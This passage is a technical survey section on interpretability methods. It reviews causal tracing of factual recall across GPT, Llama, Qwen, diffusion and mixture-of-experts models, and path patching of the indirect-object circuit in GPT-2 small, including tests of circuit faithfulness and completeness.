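Meng and colleagues chose where to make this edit based on traces that used one corruption (noise), one outcome (probability) and one window size (ten layers), averaged over many prompts in GPT-2 XL. Other researchers have since varied each of these choices. A site that appears under all these variations probably reflects how the model recalls facts, but one that depends on the corruption or outcome measure may be partly a product of the experiment.

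### Swapping the subject

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with a subject swap. For example, they paired the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with the corrupted prompt "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", whose answer is "Kyoto". They collected 145 such pairs from the datasets of Meng and colleagues. The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, and each served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gives the correct answer an average probability of 49.0 per cent on these prompts, compared with 27.0 per cent in the original sample.

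Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent MLP blocks at the last subject token. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, close to the original result. When they swapped in a different subject instead, the peak barely stood out. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap, and the gap appeared in both probabilities and logit differences. They found the same contrast in GPT-2 Large.

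The two corruptions remove different information, which may explain part of the gap. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that respond to the difference between Merkel and Biden. It misses components that only detect that the subject is a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because they behave the same way in both runs. Noise on Merkel's name also destroys the information that she is a politician. Some of the effect of restoring MLP blocks after noise may therefore come from recovering information about what kind of thing the subject is, which swapping the names leaves intact.

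This cannot easily explain the whole gap. A component that only indicates that the answer is a city should raise the logits of Paris and Kyoto about equally, leaving the difference between them almost unchanged. Yet Zhang and Nanda also found the higher peak under noise when they measured that difference.

They do not conclude that the noise result is illusory, and noise does not always produce the sharper peak. When they gave GPT-J addition and subtraction problems and restored single MLP blocks at the last token, swapping the numbers concentrated the effect up to four times as strongly as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed, so it is hard to predict from the corruption alone how strongly the effect will be concentrated in particular layers.

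### Inputs unlike anything in training

Zhang and Nanda object to noise mainly because a noisy embedding does not correspond to any token, so it can push components throughout the network outside their normal range. Restoring a component in such a run could help by repairing this damage, even if the component normally adds little information about the subject.

Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some late attention heads, known as name movers, attend to one of the names and copy it to the output. On 500 clean prompts, an average of 0.58 of their attention went to the correct name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer, and the heads showed the same attention pattern with the names reversed. Adding noise to the second "John" instead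 split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

Divided attention is weak evidence of a malfunction, because a working model would also divide its attention if it had no information about which name occurs twice. Zhang and Nanda provide more convincing evidence by restoring the clean values of the earlier heads that steer the name movers. This brought back the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). They inserted clean values in both cases, so the gap in recovery must come from the state of the rest of the network. They call this evidence tentative, and it concerns a task about names in a much smaller model, so it does not establish that the factual traces in GPT-2 XL have the same problem.

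Meng and colleagues had already tested whether their results depended on the exact form of the corruption. When they also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects became somewhat smaller but stayed concentrated at the last subject token. They also tried uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings. Both reduced the correct answer's probability enough for a trace, though the effects were smaller than with the original noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ instead of 3σ left too little difference between the clean and corrupted runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore describes the method as highly sensitive to the noise level.

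These checks make it unlikely that the early site is caused by one particular noise distribution. They do not address Zhang and Nanda's objection, because every variant still adds a random vector to the embedding. Only swapping the subject avoids this, and with the swap the peak is weak. The swap also requires a second subject of a similar kind with the same number of tokens, and Zhang and Nanda accept noise where no such subject exists.

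### Probability and logit difference

The choice of outcome also affects which token positions look important. Suppose a model can give only two answers. Raising the logit difference from −4 to −2 increases the probability of the correct answer from 1.8 to 11.9 per cent, a gain of about 10 points. Raising it by the same amount again, from −2 to 0, increases the probability to 50 per cent, a gain of 38 points. Probabilities therefore emphasise restorations that nearly recover the correct answer, while logit differences also show smaller steps towards it.

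Zhang and Nanda restored windows of five MLP blocks at every token of the prompt. They then added up the effects over all layers and divided the sum for the last subject token by the sum for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio for probability | Ratio for logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 means that the last subject token has the larger effect. With noise and logit differences, the ratio is below 1, so the larger effect originally found at that token depends partly on measuring probabilities. The sums cover all layers, whereas the original hypothesis concerns the middle ones. The earliest MLP blocks have a large influence in GPT-2 regardless of the task and may account for some of the change. The ratios therefore weaken the claim that the last subject token dominates overall, but they do not rule out a peak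 at that token in the middle layers.

Probability is also a weak measure because it cannot fall below zero. In the task about John and Mary, a swap reduces the original answer's probability to 0.03, so a head that suppresses this answer can lower it by at most three more percentage points. Two heads in GPT-2 small are known to work against the correct name. After a swap, Zhang and Nanda detected both with logit differences but only one with probabilities. The trace of 1,000 facts has the same limitation, because corruption left the probability so low that a harmful component could reduce it only slightly.

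To compute a logit difference, we have to choose a wrong answer to compare with the correct one. Swapping the subject gives us a wrong answer to use, but adding noise doesn't. Zhang and Nanda used the paired prompt's answer in both cases. If the correct answer is "Paris" and the wrong one is "Kyoto", a component that helps the model distinguish between them counts as important, even if it does little to distinguish Paris from Lyon.

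### Single layers and windows

The original trace restored MLP blocks in windows of ten layers, so it could not show whether many blocks each make a small contribution or have an effect only in combination. Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP block separately, added up the effects of neighbouring blocks, and compared the highest sum with the peak effect of restoring the same number of blocks together. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured effects in probability, as in the original trace, the joint peak was 1.40 times the highest sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five, and 1.59 times for ten.

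For ten layers, the separate effects therefore add up to about 63 per cent of the joint peak. Accumulation could explain most of the peak, but a substantial part appears only when the blocks are restored together. The curved relation between logits and probabilities may produce some of this excess, but probably not all of it, because joint restoration usually exceeded the sum by at least 20 per cent across combinations of window size, corruption and outcome.

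Zhang and Nanda suggest two mechanisms. First, when only one block is restored, the blocks above it still compute their outputs from a partly corrupted residual stream and add more corrupted information to it. Restoring a window of blocks keeps that information out. Second, several blocks may together perform a computation that no single block can complete. Both mechanisms are interactions like those in the toy model.

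Traces of single layers show a weak peak or none. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the highest value in the middle of the network is at layer 15, and it is barely higher than the values at nearby layers. This supports reading the original peak at layer 17 as the centre of an effective range of layers.

### Several phrasings of one fact

An average also hides how far the peak moves between prompts. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a program for tracing and editing language models interactively. They used it to trace several prompts in GPT-2 XL and report the layer that each trace selected:

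| Prompt | Selected layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |
| Elon Musk was born in | 7 |

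The peaks for the three prompts about the Eiffel Tower are up to eight layers apart, even though the model's weights are the same for all seven prompts. If each trace identified the one layer that stores the fact, those three peaks should be at the same layer.

Two of these prompts begin with the same words, "The Eiffel Tower". Each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the clean activations at these words are identical in both prompts. The peak still moves from layer 16 to layer 20. This difference must come from how later positions use the subject's activations or from chance variation in the noise, so the peak does not depend only on how the model processes the subject.

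The disagreement may be smaller than it seems. If the program uses ten-layer windows like those of Meng and colleagues, the windows centred on layers 12, 16 and 20 all contain layers 16 and 17, as do the windows for the Space Needle. A broad, fairly flat peak can move by several layers when the underlying curve changes only slightly. Benz and colleagues observed that the results tended to converge on a similar region, and concluded that tracing may not be suitable for identifying a single layer. They report only individual prompts, so we can't estimate from their results how much the peak typically varies.

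### Recall, heuristics and guesses

The model can also arrive at its answers in different ways for different prompts. In the trace of Madame de Montesson's place of death, GPT-2 XL may have inferred France from the word "Madame". In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that they associate with the original trace. They judged that 510 of these predictions probably relied on such shortcuts and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

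They then built datasets that separate four cases:

- **Exact recall:** a correct, confident prediction about a well-known subject, with no sign of a shortcut.
- **Heuristics:** a confident prediction about an invented person, based on a cue such as a Korean-sounding name.
- **Guesswork:** a plausible prediction that does not hold up when the wording changes.
- **Generic text:** the continuation of an ordinary sentence from Wikipedia in which no fact is due.

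They counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's three most probable tokens for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. They judged whether a fact was well known by the number of views of its subject's Wikipedia page. They traced 1,000 samples of each kind in GPT-2 XL and divided every effect by the probability lost to the noise to make the four cases comparable.

Only exact recall produced a clear peak for the middle MLP blocks at the last subject token. These blocks had no special importance for generic text. No position was decisive for heuristics, although the last subject token had more influence than in generic text. The decisive states for generic text and guesses were in the late layers at the last prompt token, where exact recall had a much smaller peak. Traces of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters led to the same conclusions. A small classifier identified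 the type of prediction from the trace in 72 per cent of cases for GPT-2 XL, and in 78 and 74 per cent for the two Llama models, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

These results support the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues in one respect, because the early MLP site is most distinct when the model has probably memorised the fact. They also show that an average can mislead. Saynova and colleagues found the familiar peak when they traced a mixture of exact recall, heuristics and guesses in about equal shares, even though the heuristics and guesses, about two thirds of the sample, would not have produced it alone.

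The four cases differ in more than how the model reaches its answer. Exact recall involves famous subjects, while the heuristics involve made-up names. The early MLP site might therefore reflect recognition of a familiar name, whether or not the model uses the fact the prompt asks for. The exact-recall samples for GPT-2 XL also come from only 191 distinct facts, in many phrasings. Saynova and colleagues add that the results within each case vary with the probability of the prediction, so some of the contrast may be due to confidence.

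Comparing factual recall with something a model learns that is not a fact about the world would help to interpret the early site. For this comparison, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* traces grammatical agreement, such as the choice between a singular and a plural form. If factual recall and agreement share an MLP site, that site would be hard to explain as a store of facts alone.

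### Other GPT models

Meng and colleagues repeated their trace in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and six billion parameters, and in GPT-NeoX, which has 44 layers and 20 billion. They used the same prompts as for GPT-2 XL but left out those for which each larger model predicted a different object. Both models again had an early site at the last subject token, with a large contribution from MLP blocks, and a late site dominated by attention. The early site also appeared in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, with 334 and 774 million parameters, although the layer with the strongest effect varied between models.

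Attention in the first few layers at the last subject token was more prominent in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that the attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts, or that a model with fewer layers may have to gather the pieces of a name within one or two layers. The later severed trace of GPT-J, in which attention at the subject mattered little, fits the second explanation. GPT-NeoX also differed at earlier tokens of the subject, where restoring clean hidden states lowered the probability of the right answer below its level when the whole subject was corrupted.

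### Early attention in Qwen models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) presents the clearest challenge to the role of the MLP blocks. It traced 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact prompts that the model under study completed correctly. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP blocks at the last subject token had a strong effect, as expected. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, restoring early attention had a notably strong effect, highly concentrated in the fourth layer.

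They then severed either attention or the MLP blocks in the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table gives the resulting reduction in the average indirect effect, rounded to whole per cent:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Severing attention thus made the least difference in the two models where restoring it had looked so important. Choe and colleagues infer that severing does not suppress attention enough, because information can reach the answer by other routes when one is blocked. They replaced it with a knockout, which sets the output of attention or the MLP block to zero at the last subject token in five consecutive layers. Knocking out early attention in the Qwen-based models substantially lowered the study's measure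 of factual prediction.

The low figures for attention do not necessarily mean that severing failed, because the restored hidden state may already include what early attention contributes, as in GPT-J. The knockout instead tests whether the model depends on this attention output in an otherwise normal run. Both results can be correct, and together they suggest that Qwen models use early attention to build the subject's representation and MLP blocks to process it further.

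Choe and colleagues also measured a different outcome in the knockout experiment. They took the 50 most probable tokens after the intervention and counted how many were similar in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. A drop in this count shows that the model produces fewer words associated with the subject, but the model may still recall the fact in the prompt. Setting outputs to zero can also disrupt a model for unrelated reasons. The experiment is good evidence that early attention matters in these models, but much weaker evidence that it stores the facts.

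Early attention remained stronger in the Qwen-based models than in the GPT models when Choe and colleagues used 100 prompts with single-token subjects. This suggests that the effect doesn't arise only because Qwen models need to combine the tokens of a long name, and it makes an explanation by attention weights more plausible. If a one-token subject opens the prompt, a head at that position can attend only to the subject, so it acts as a fixed linear transformation of its input and could add learned associations much as an MLP block does.

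Several other models complicate the division into families. Early attention also contributed strongly in GPT-2 Large, and knocking out early attention reduced factual prediction in Llama-3.2-3B. In the wider set of Qwen models, restoration showed effects in both MLP blocks and attention in the early layers. DeepSeek models derived from Qwen resembled Qwen, and the one derived from Llama resembled Llama, so the pattern seems to come from the base model and survive further training. MLP width, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size each failed to explain the difference.

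### Masked diffusion models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* provides an independent check on the Qwen results. A masked diffusion model starts with masked tokens in place of the answer and fills them in over several steps, attending to the text on both sides. The study compares LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, using the instruction-tuned version of each. All four models show an early site at the last subject token, where the effect comes mainly from MLP blocks. Qwen and Dream also have a secondary early attention effect. These results support Choe and colleagues' finding that early attention is more important in Qwen than in Llama, but contradict their stronger claim that it outweighs the MLP blocks.

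The position of the early site is more surprising in a masked diffusion model than in GPT. In GPT, the last subject token is the first position with access to the whole name, which is enough to give it a special role. In LLaDA and Dream, every token of the name can attend to all the others, yet the strongest effect still occurs at the last one. LLaDA is the more informative case because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the site.

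The peaks in both diffusion models are weaker and more spread out. Since traces tend to be sharper for facts a model is confident about, the study compared the models on facts with similar clean probabilities. The diffusion models had weaker peaks at every level of confidence. This suggests that recall is more widely distributed in these models, although its centre is in a similar place.

### Mixture-of-experts models

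Many recent language models replace each MLP block with a set of smaller networks called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token, so restoring the whole block doesn't show which experts matter. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of 128 experts per token in each of its 48 layers, and Mixtral-8x7B uses two of eight in each of its 32.

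They added noise to the subject and restored blocks at the last token of the prompt. They then measured the logit difference between the correct object and a false one, such as "Virginia" and "Milan" for the location of Virginia State Route 33. For each model, they used 128 facts to select a layer and an expert, and measured the effects of both on another 128 facts so that the selection could not inflate the result.

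In Qwen3, restoring the block in layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the false one by about 2.5. A single expert accounted for about half of this gain and helped more than the other active experts in the layer, but restoring it never made the correct object the most probable token. In Mixtral, restoring layer 19 raised the difference by 0.46, but the selected expert helped less than its active neighbour. Restoring the two experts chosen by the router together raised the difference by 0.30 more on average than restoring other pairs from the same layer.

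Lu and colleagues patched only the last token of the prompt, so their results don't cover the early site. They show that MLP-type blocks can have a measurable effect at the late site, where the GPT-2 XL averages had pointed mainly to attention. In one of their two models a single expert accounts for much of the effect, while in the other the effect comes from a pair of experts and neither accounts for it alone. Lu and colleagues caution that the models differ in too many ways to attribute this difference to the number of experts.

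### What recurs across settings

The most stable finding is that clean activations at the last subject token, in the early to middle layers, help restore a known fact. This holds for GPT models of very different sizes, for Llama and Qwen, and for diffusion models with a different training objective. MLP blocks usually contribute to the restoration, but not always more than attention does. No single layer stands out consistently, even across phrasings of the same fact in the same model.

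This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because all the comparisons between models in this section corrupt the subject with noise, and those that examine the last subject token measure restoration by the probability of the answer. These two choices made the early site look strongest in Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 XL. Repeating the comparisons with swapped subjects and logit differences would show how much of the common pattern is due to the shared method.

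## Patching single paths in GPT-2 small

Activation patching replaces a node's whole output for every later component that reads it, so the measured effect combines all routes from the node to the answer. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL helps bring back the answer "Seattle", but the trace does not show which attention heads read those outputs, or whether a head copies them as values or uses them as keys to decide where to attend. A weak effect is also ambiguous, because positive and negative contributions along different routes can cancel.

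Path patching changes what one component receives from another and keeps the other routes fixed. Wang and colleagues developed it to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause, and the obvious wrong one is "John", its subject. The model has to detect that "John" occurs twice and carry this information to the last token. It needs no memorised facts about either person, because both names are in the prompt.

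They generated such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the two names in either order. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, or odds of about 35 to one. The model ranked the correct name higher in 99.3 per cent of the sentences and gave it an average probability of 49 per cent. For each sentence they also made a counterfactual prompt from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in these prompts, so nothing indicates which of the first two names is the answer.

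### Four passes for one path

A path in this method runs from a sender, which is one attention head, to a receiver. The receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its output. Testing one path takes four passes:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt and again save every head's output.
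3. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output replaced by its counterfactual value and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Record the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and let everything after the receiver respond.

The change in logit difference between the second and fourth passes measures the importance of the path. Suppose the sender is in layer 3 and the receiver is in layer 9. The other heads are frozen in the third pass because otherwise a head in layer 6 could read the sender's changed output and pass the change on, and the receiver would get it by two routes. In the fourth pass nothing before the receiver has changed, so any effect on the answer must come from how the receiver processes its new input.

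Because the residual stream is a sum, the recorded input is easy to write down. Before layer normalisation it is

u* = u + (h* − h) + the sum of m*(j) − m(j) over the MLP blocks between sender and receiver

where u is the receiver's original input, h and h* are the sender's original and counterfactual outputs, and m(j) and m*(j) are the outputs of MLP block j before and after the change to the sender. The last term is there because Wang and colleagues freeze only heads and recompute the MLP blocks.

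The procedure removes information from a run on the original prompt, whereas the traces of GPT-2 XL restored clean values. A researcher has to repeat it for every candidate sender and average over many prompts, more than 200 pairs in this case. The computation required grows quickly with model size. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives this as the reason for checking its findings by path patching in Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, rather than in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

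### From the answer back to the first "John"

Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. With the final residual stream as the receiver, they tried each of the model's 144 heads as the sender at the last token. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting at 0.)

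The size of an effect does not show what a head does, so Wang and colleagues ran experiments on the heads that each search found. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend mainly to "Mary", and the more they attend to a name, the more they write in the direction that raises its logit. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the hidden state at a name by each head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended to that name alone, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head, so they call these heads name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers limit the model's loss when its answer is wrong.

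The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Their keys at "Mary" cannot explain this, because GPT-2 computes them before the second "John" appears. Wang and colleagues therefore made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four heads with a significant effect: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues call these four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. Activation patching could have shown that these heads matter, but not that they act by changing where other heads attend.

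The S-inhibition heads read mostly from the second "John", and what they pass on could be the name itself or the position where it first occurred. To separate these, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from altered prompts. An unrelated repeated name in the same positions reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the name but exchanging the positions of the two names in the first clause reduced it to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Over six such combinations, the result was close to

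logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore counts more than twice as much as the name. The heads communicate largely by a pointer to an earlier place in the text.

Tracing the values of the S-inhibition heads led to four heads that act at the second "John". Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token after the first "John" and turned out to be induction heads, whose keys depend on heads 2.2 and 4.11. Three more heads, with similar but less clear attention patterns, act through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Wang and colleagues did not check in the weights how any of these heads computes the position signal, so this part of the explanation rests only on attention patterns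 and patching.

The table follows the information forwards, from the first "John" to the output.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after the first "John" | Mark this token as preceded by "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Detect the earlier "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Do the same by way of the previous token heads |
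| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Layer 9: heads 0 and 7; layer 10: heads 1, 2, 6 and 10; layer 11: heads 2 and 9 | Last token | Copy "Mary" mainly when the name movers are knocked out |

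The circuit contains 26 heads, or 18 per cent of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues give a figure of 1.1 per cent because they count every head separately at every token position, and each head in the circuit is active at only one position in a sentence of about 16 tokens. Neither figure includes the MLP blocks.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding circuits, calls the task behind this circuit the most replicated in its field. *ObserverBench* (2026) uses the name movers, their backups and the negative heads as a known structure for testing predictions about interventions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched one head at a time at the last token and again found the largest positive effects in the three name movers and a strong negative effect in head 10.7, although it labels 10.7 a backup head.

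Those checks concern nodes. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) tested the edges without patching. They used a single run of the model to calculate how much each earlier head contributes to a later head's queries, keys and values. The S-inhibition heads were among the contributors to the name movers' queries in every case, with a median rank of first, and to their keys in 48 per cent of cases, with a median rank of tenth. Chen and colleagues stress that a large contribution need not be a large causal effect, and some components in layer 0 contribute heavily to every prompt whether or not a name repeats. The agreement is still good evidence for the query edge, because the calculation does not use the counterfactual prompts or the freezing that path patching depends on.

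### Which routes count as direct

Because the MLP blocks respond in the third pass, the "direct" effect of head 9.9 on the output includes its effect through the MLP blocks of layers 9, 10 and 11. As in the toy model, the size of a direct effect depends on whether the graph includes these blocks as nodes, and Wang and colleagues' graph omits them.

The MLP blocks of GPT-2 small matter for the task. Knocking out the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any one of the other eleven has little effect, but knocking out all eleven together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The model therefore needs the later MLP blocks as a group, and the circuit of 26 heads completes the sentences only because these blocks are left running.

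Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, treated MLP blocks as separate nodes. They studied the same model on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should continue with a number above 32. In the counterfactual prompt, the war begins in 1701, so almost any number would be a valid continuation. Because the MLP blocks are nodes, the direct path from block 10 to the output can be patched without changing the path through block 11, and vice versa.

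The strongest direct effects came from the MLP blocks of layers 8 to 11, along with head 9.1. Several heads in layers 5 to 9 acted largely through these blocks. The heads bring the starting year to the last token, and the blocks then raise the probability of later years. If the graph included only heads, the same heads would seem to produce the answer directly, and the graph would not show the comparison of years as a separate step. In the traces of GPT-2 XL, MLP blocks play a large part in factual recall, so a path-patching study of facts that left them out of the graph might miss the step of most interest.

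Hanna and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole, measuring the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid years. This difference is 81.7 per cent in the full model. When they gave the original prompt only to the circuit's paths and the counterfactual to everything else, it was still 72.7 per cent. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −36.6 per cent. On these prompts, the circuit is therefore nearly sufficient, and the rest of the model cannot do the task without it.

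### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A search that follows the strongest path at each step can miss weaker paths and components that matter only together. Wang and colleagues therefore defined three tests for the finished circuit. Let M be the whole model, and let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit C is set to its average output over counterfactual prompts from the same template.

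- **Faithfulness:** F(C) should be close to F(M), so that the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K) for every set K of heads in the circuit, so that the two stay alike when both lose the same parts.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit there should be a set K such that F(C without K) changes clearly when v is removed too.

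Completeness is needed because a model may have redundant mechanisms. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and either one can produce the answer, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model makes the circuit fail, while the model can still produce the answer using the other mechanism.

The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87 per cent of the performance. (The table of minimality results in the paper's appendix implies a value of 2.62 for the intact circuit, or 74 per cent, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

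The circuit is less convincing on completeness. With 26 heads there are about 67 million sets K, too many to try them all. Randomly chosen sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps between the circuit and the model. Wang and colleagues then built sets greedily, adding at each step whichever of ten randomly drawn heads widened the gap most. These sets produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. One of them consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Such mixtures show that the circuit is missing something but give little indication of what it is.

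Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and kept only two of the induction heads and two of the duplicate token heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than that of the full circuit. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete. The extra heads in the full circuit therefore improve the explanation, although the smaller circuit would have looked better if judged by faithfulness alone.

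In the minimality test, removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value for some set K. This threshold is low, and the test ignores the direction of the change. Name mover 9.6 passed because removing it after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Duplicate token head 0.1 has the largest effect in the table. Removing it after the other two duplicate token heads lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60.

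Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that Wang and colleagues found the circuit by patching paths but tested it by removing nodes. Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test on edges, removing every connection outside the circuit, including those between the circuit's own heads. At the specified token positions, the median score rose to well over 100 per cent. Such a score means the circuit gives the correct name a larger lead than the full model does, so the omitted edges reduce that lead on balance. The score fell when they used values from individual counterfactual prompts instead of averages, and also when they ignored token positions.

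The figure of 87 per cent also compares two averages, which can hide large errors in both directions. Miller and colleagues found that scores for single prompts varied widely, with some below zero and some far above 100 per cent. They conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual sentences. Dividing by logit differences near zero partly explains the extreme percentages, but the middle half of the scores also varied widely.

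Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three stricter statistical tests. An ideal circuit should beat the full model on about half of the prompts and lose on the other half. When the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score should be unrelated to the full model's. Every edge in the circuit should also matter more than edges added at random. The circuit for indirect objects failed all three tests, while two circuits that researchers had built into small models by hand passed them all. Shi and colleagues report that the circuits found in trained models are still far from random subgraphs. The failed tests are evidence that the circuit doesn't fully explain the behaviour, but they don't cast doubt on the individual paths.

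Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by identifying the name that has not been repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John, which should not cause errors, left the error rate at 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The result still supports the central role of duplicate detection, and it does not depend on any choice about patching because they changed only the text.

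### A separate copy of the input for every path

The procedure with a sender and a receiver tests one link at a time, but researchers often want to test a claim about many paths or about a chain of several heads. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), for example, used path patching in GPT-Neo-1.3B to find a chain of three heads, in layers 6, 9 and 13, through which a person's name affects the choice of pronoun. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to any set of paths from input to output.

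They rewrite the graph so that each path has its own copy of the input, which for the toy model gave

y = x₀ + 2x₁ + max(0, x₂ + 2x₃ − 3)

Here, for instance, x₃ affects the output only through h and then m. A hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. To test it, the researcher sets the copies on the listed paths to the original input and all other copies to a counterfactual input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

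Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same counterfactual for all the unlisted paths. Suppose three identical components compute some quantity and a later one averages their outputs. If each of the three received a different counterfactual, the average would be a mixture that no single input would produce, and the later component might respond to it oddly. A shared counterfactual keeps the average at a value that could occur in a normal run. It also saves computation, because identical parts of the expanded graph need to run only once.

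The average unexplained effect is the average difference between the original output and the output with the unlisted paths changed. The measure of difference is the researcher's choice, for example the absolute difference between two numbers. Dividing by the average total effect, which is the difference when all paths receive the counterfactual, gives the proportion explained:

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

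A hypothesis that lists every path scores 100 per cent, and one that lists none scores 0. Scores below 0 are possible, because changing some paths can disturb the output more than changing all of them. The toy model has four paths, a clean output of 9 and a total effect of 9, so the scores are easy to work out:

| Paths left out of the hypothesis | Output | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
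|---|---|---|---|
| x to m | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| x through h to m | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Both paths into m | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| x through h to the output | 5 | 4 | 56% |

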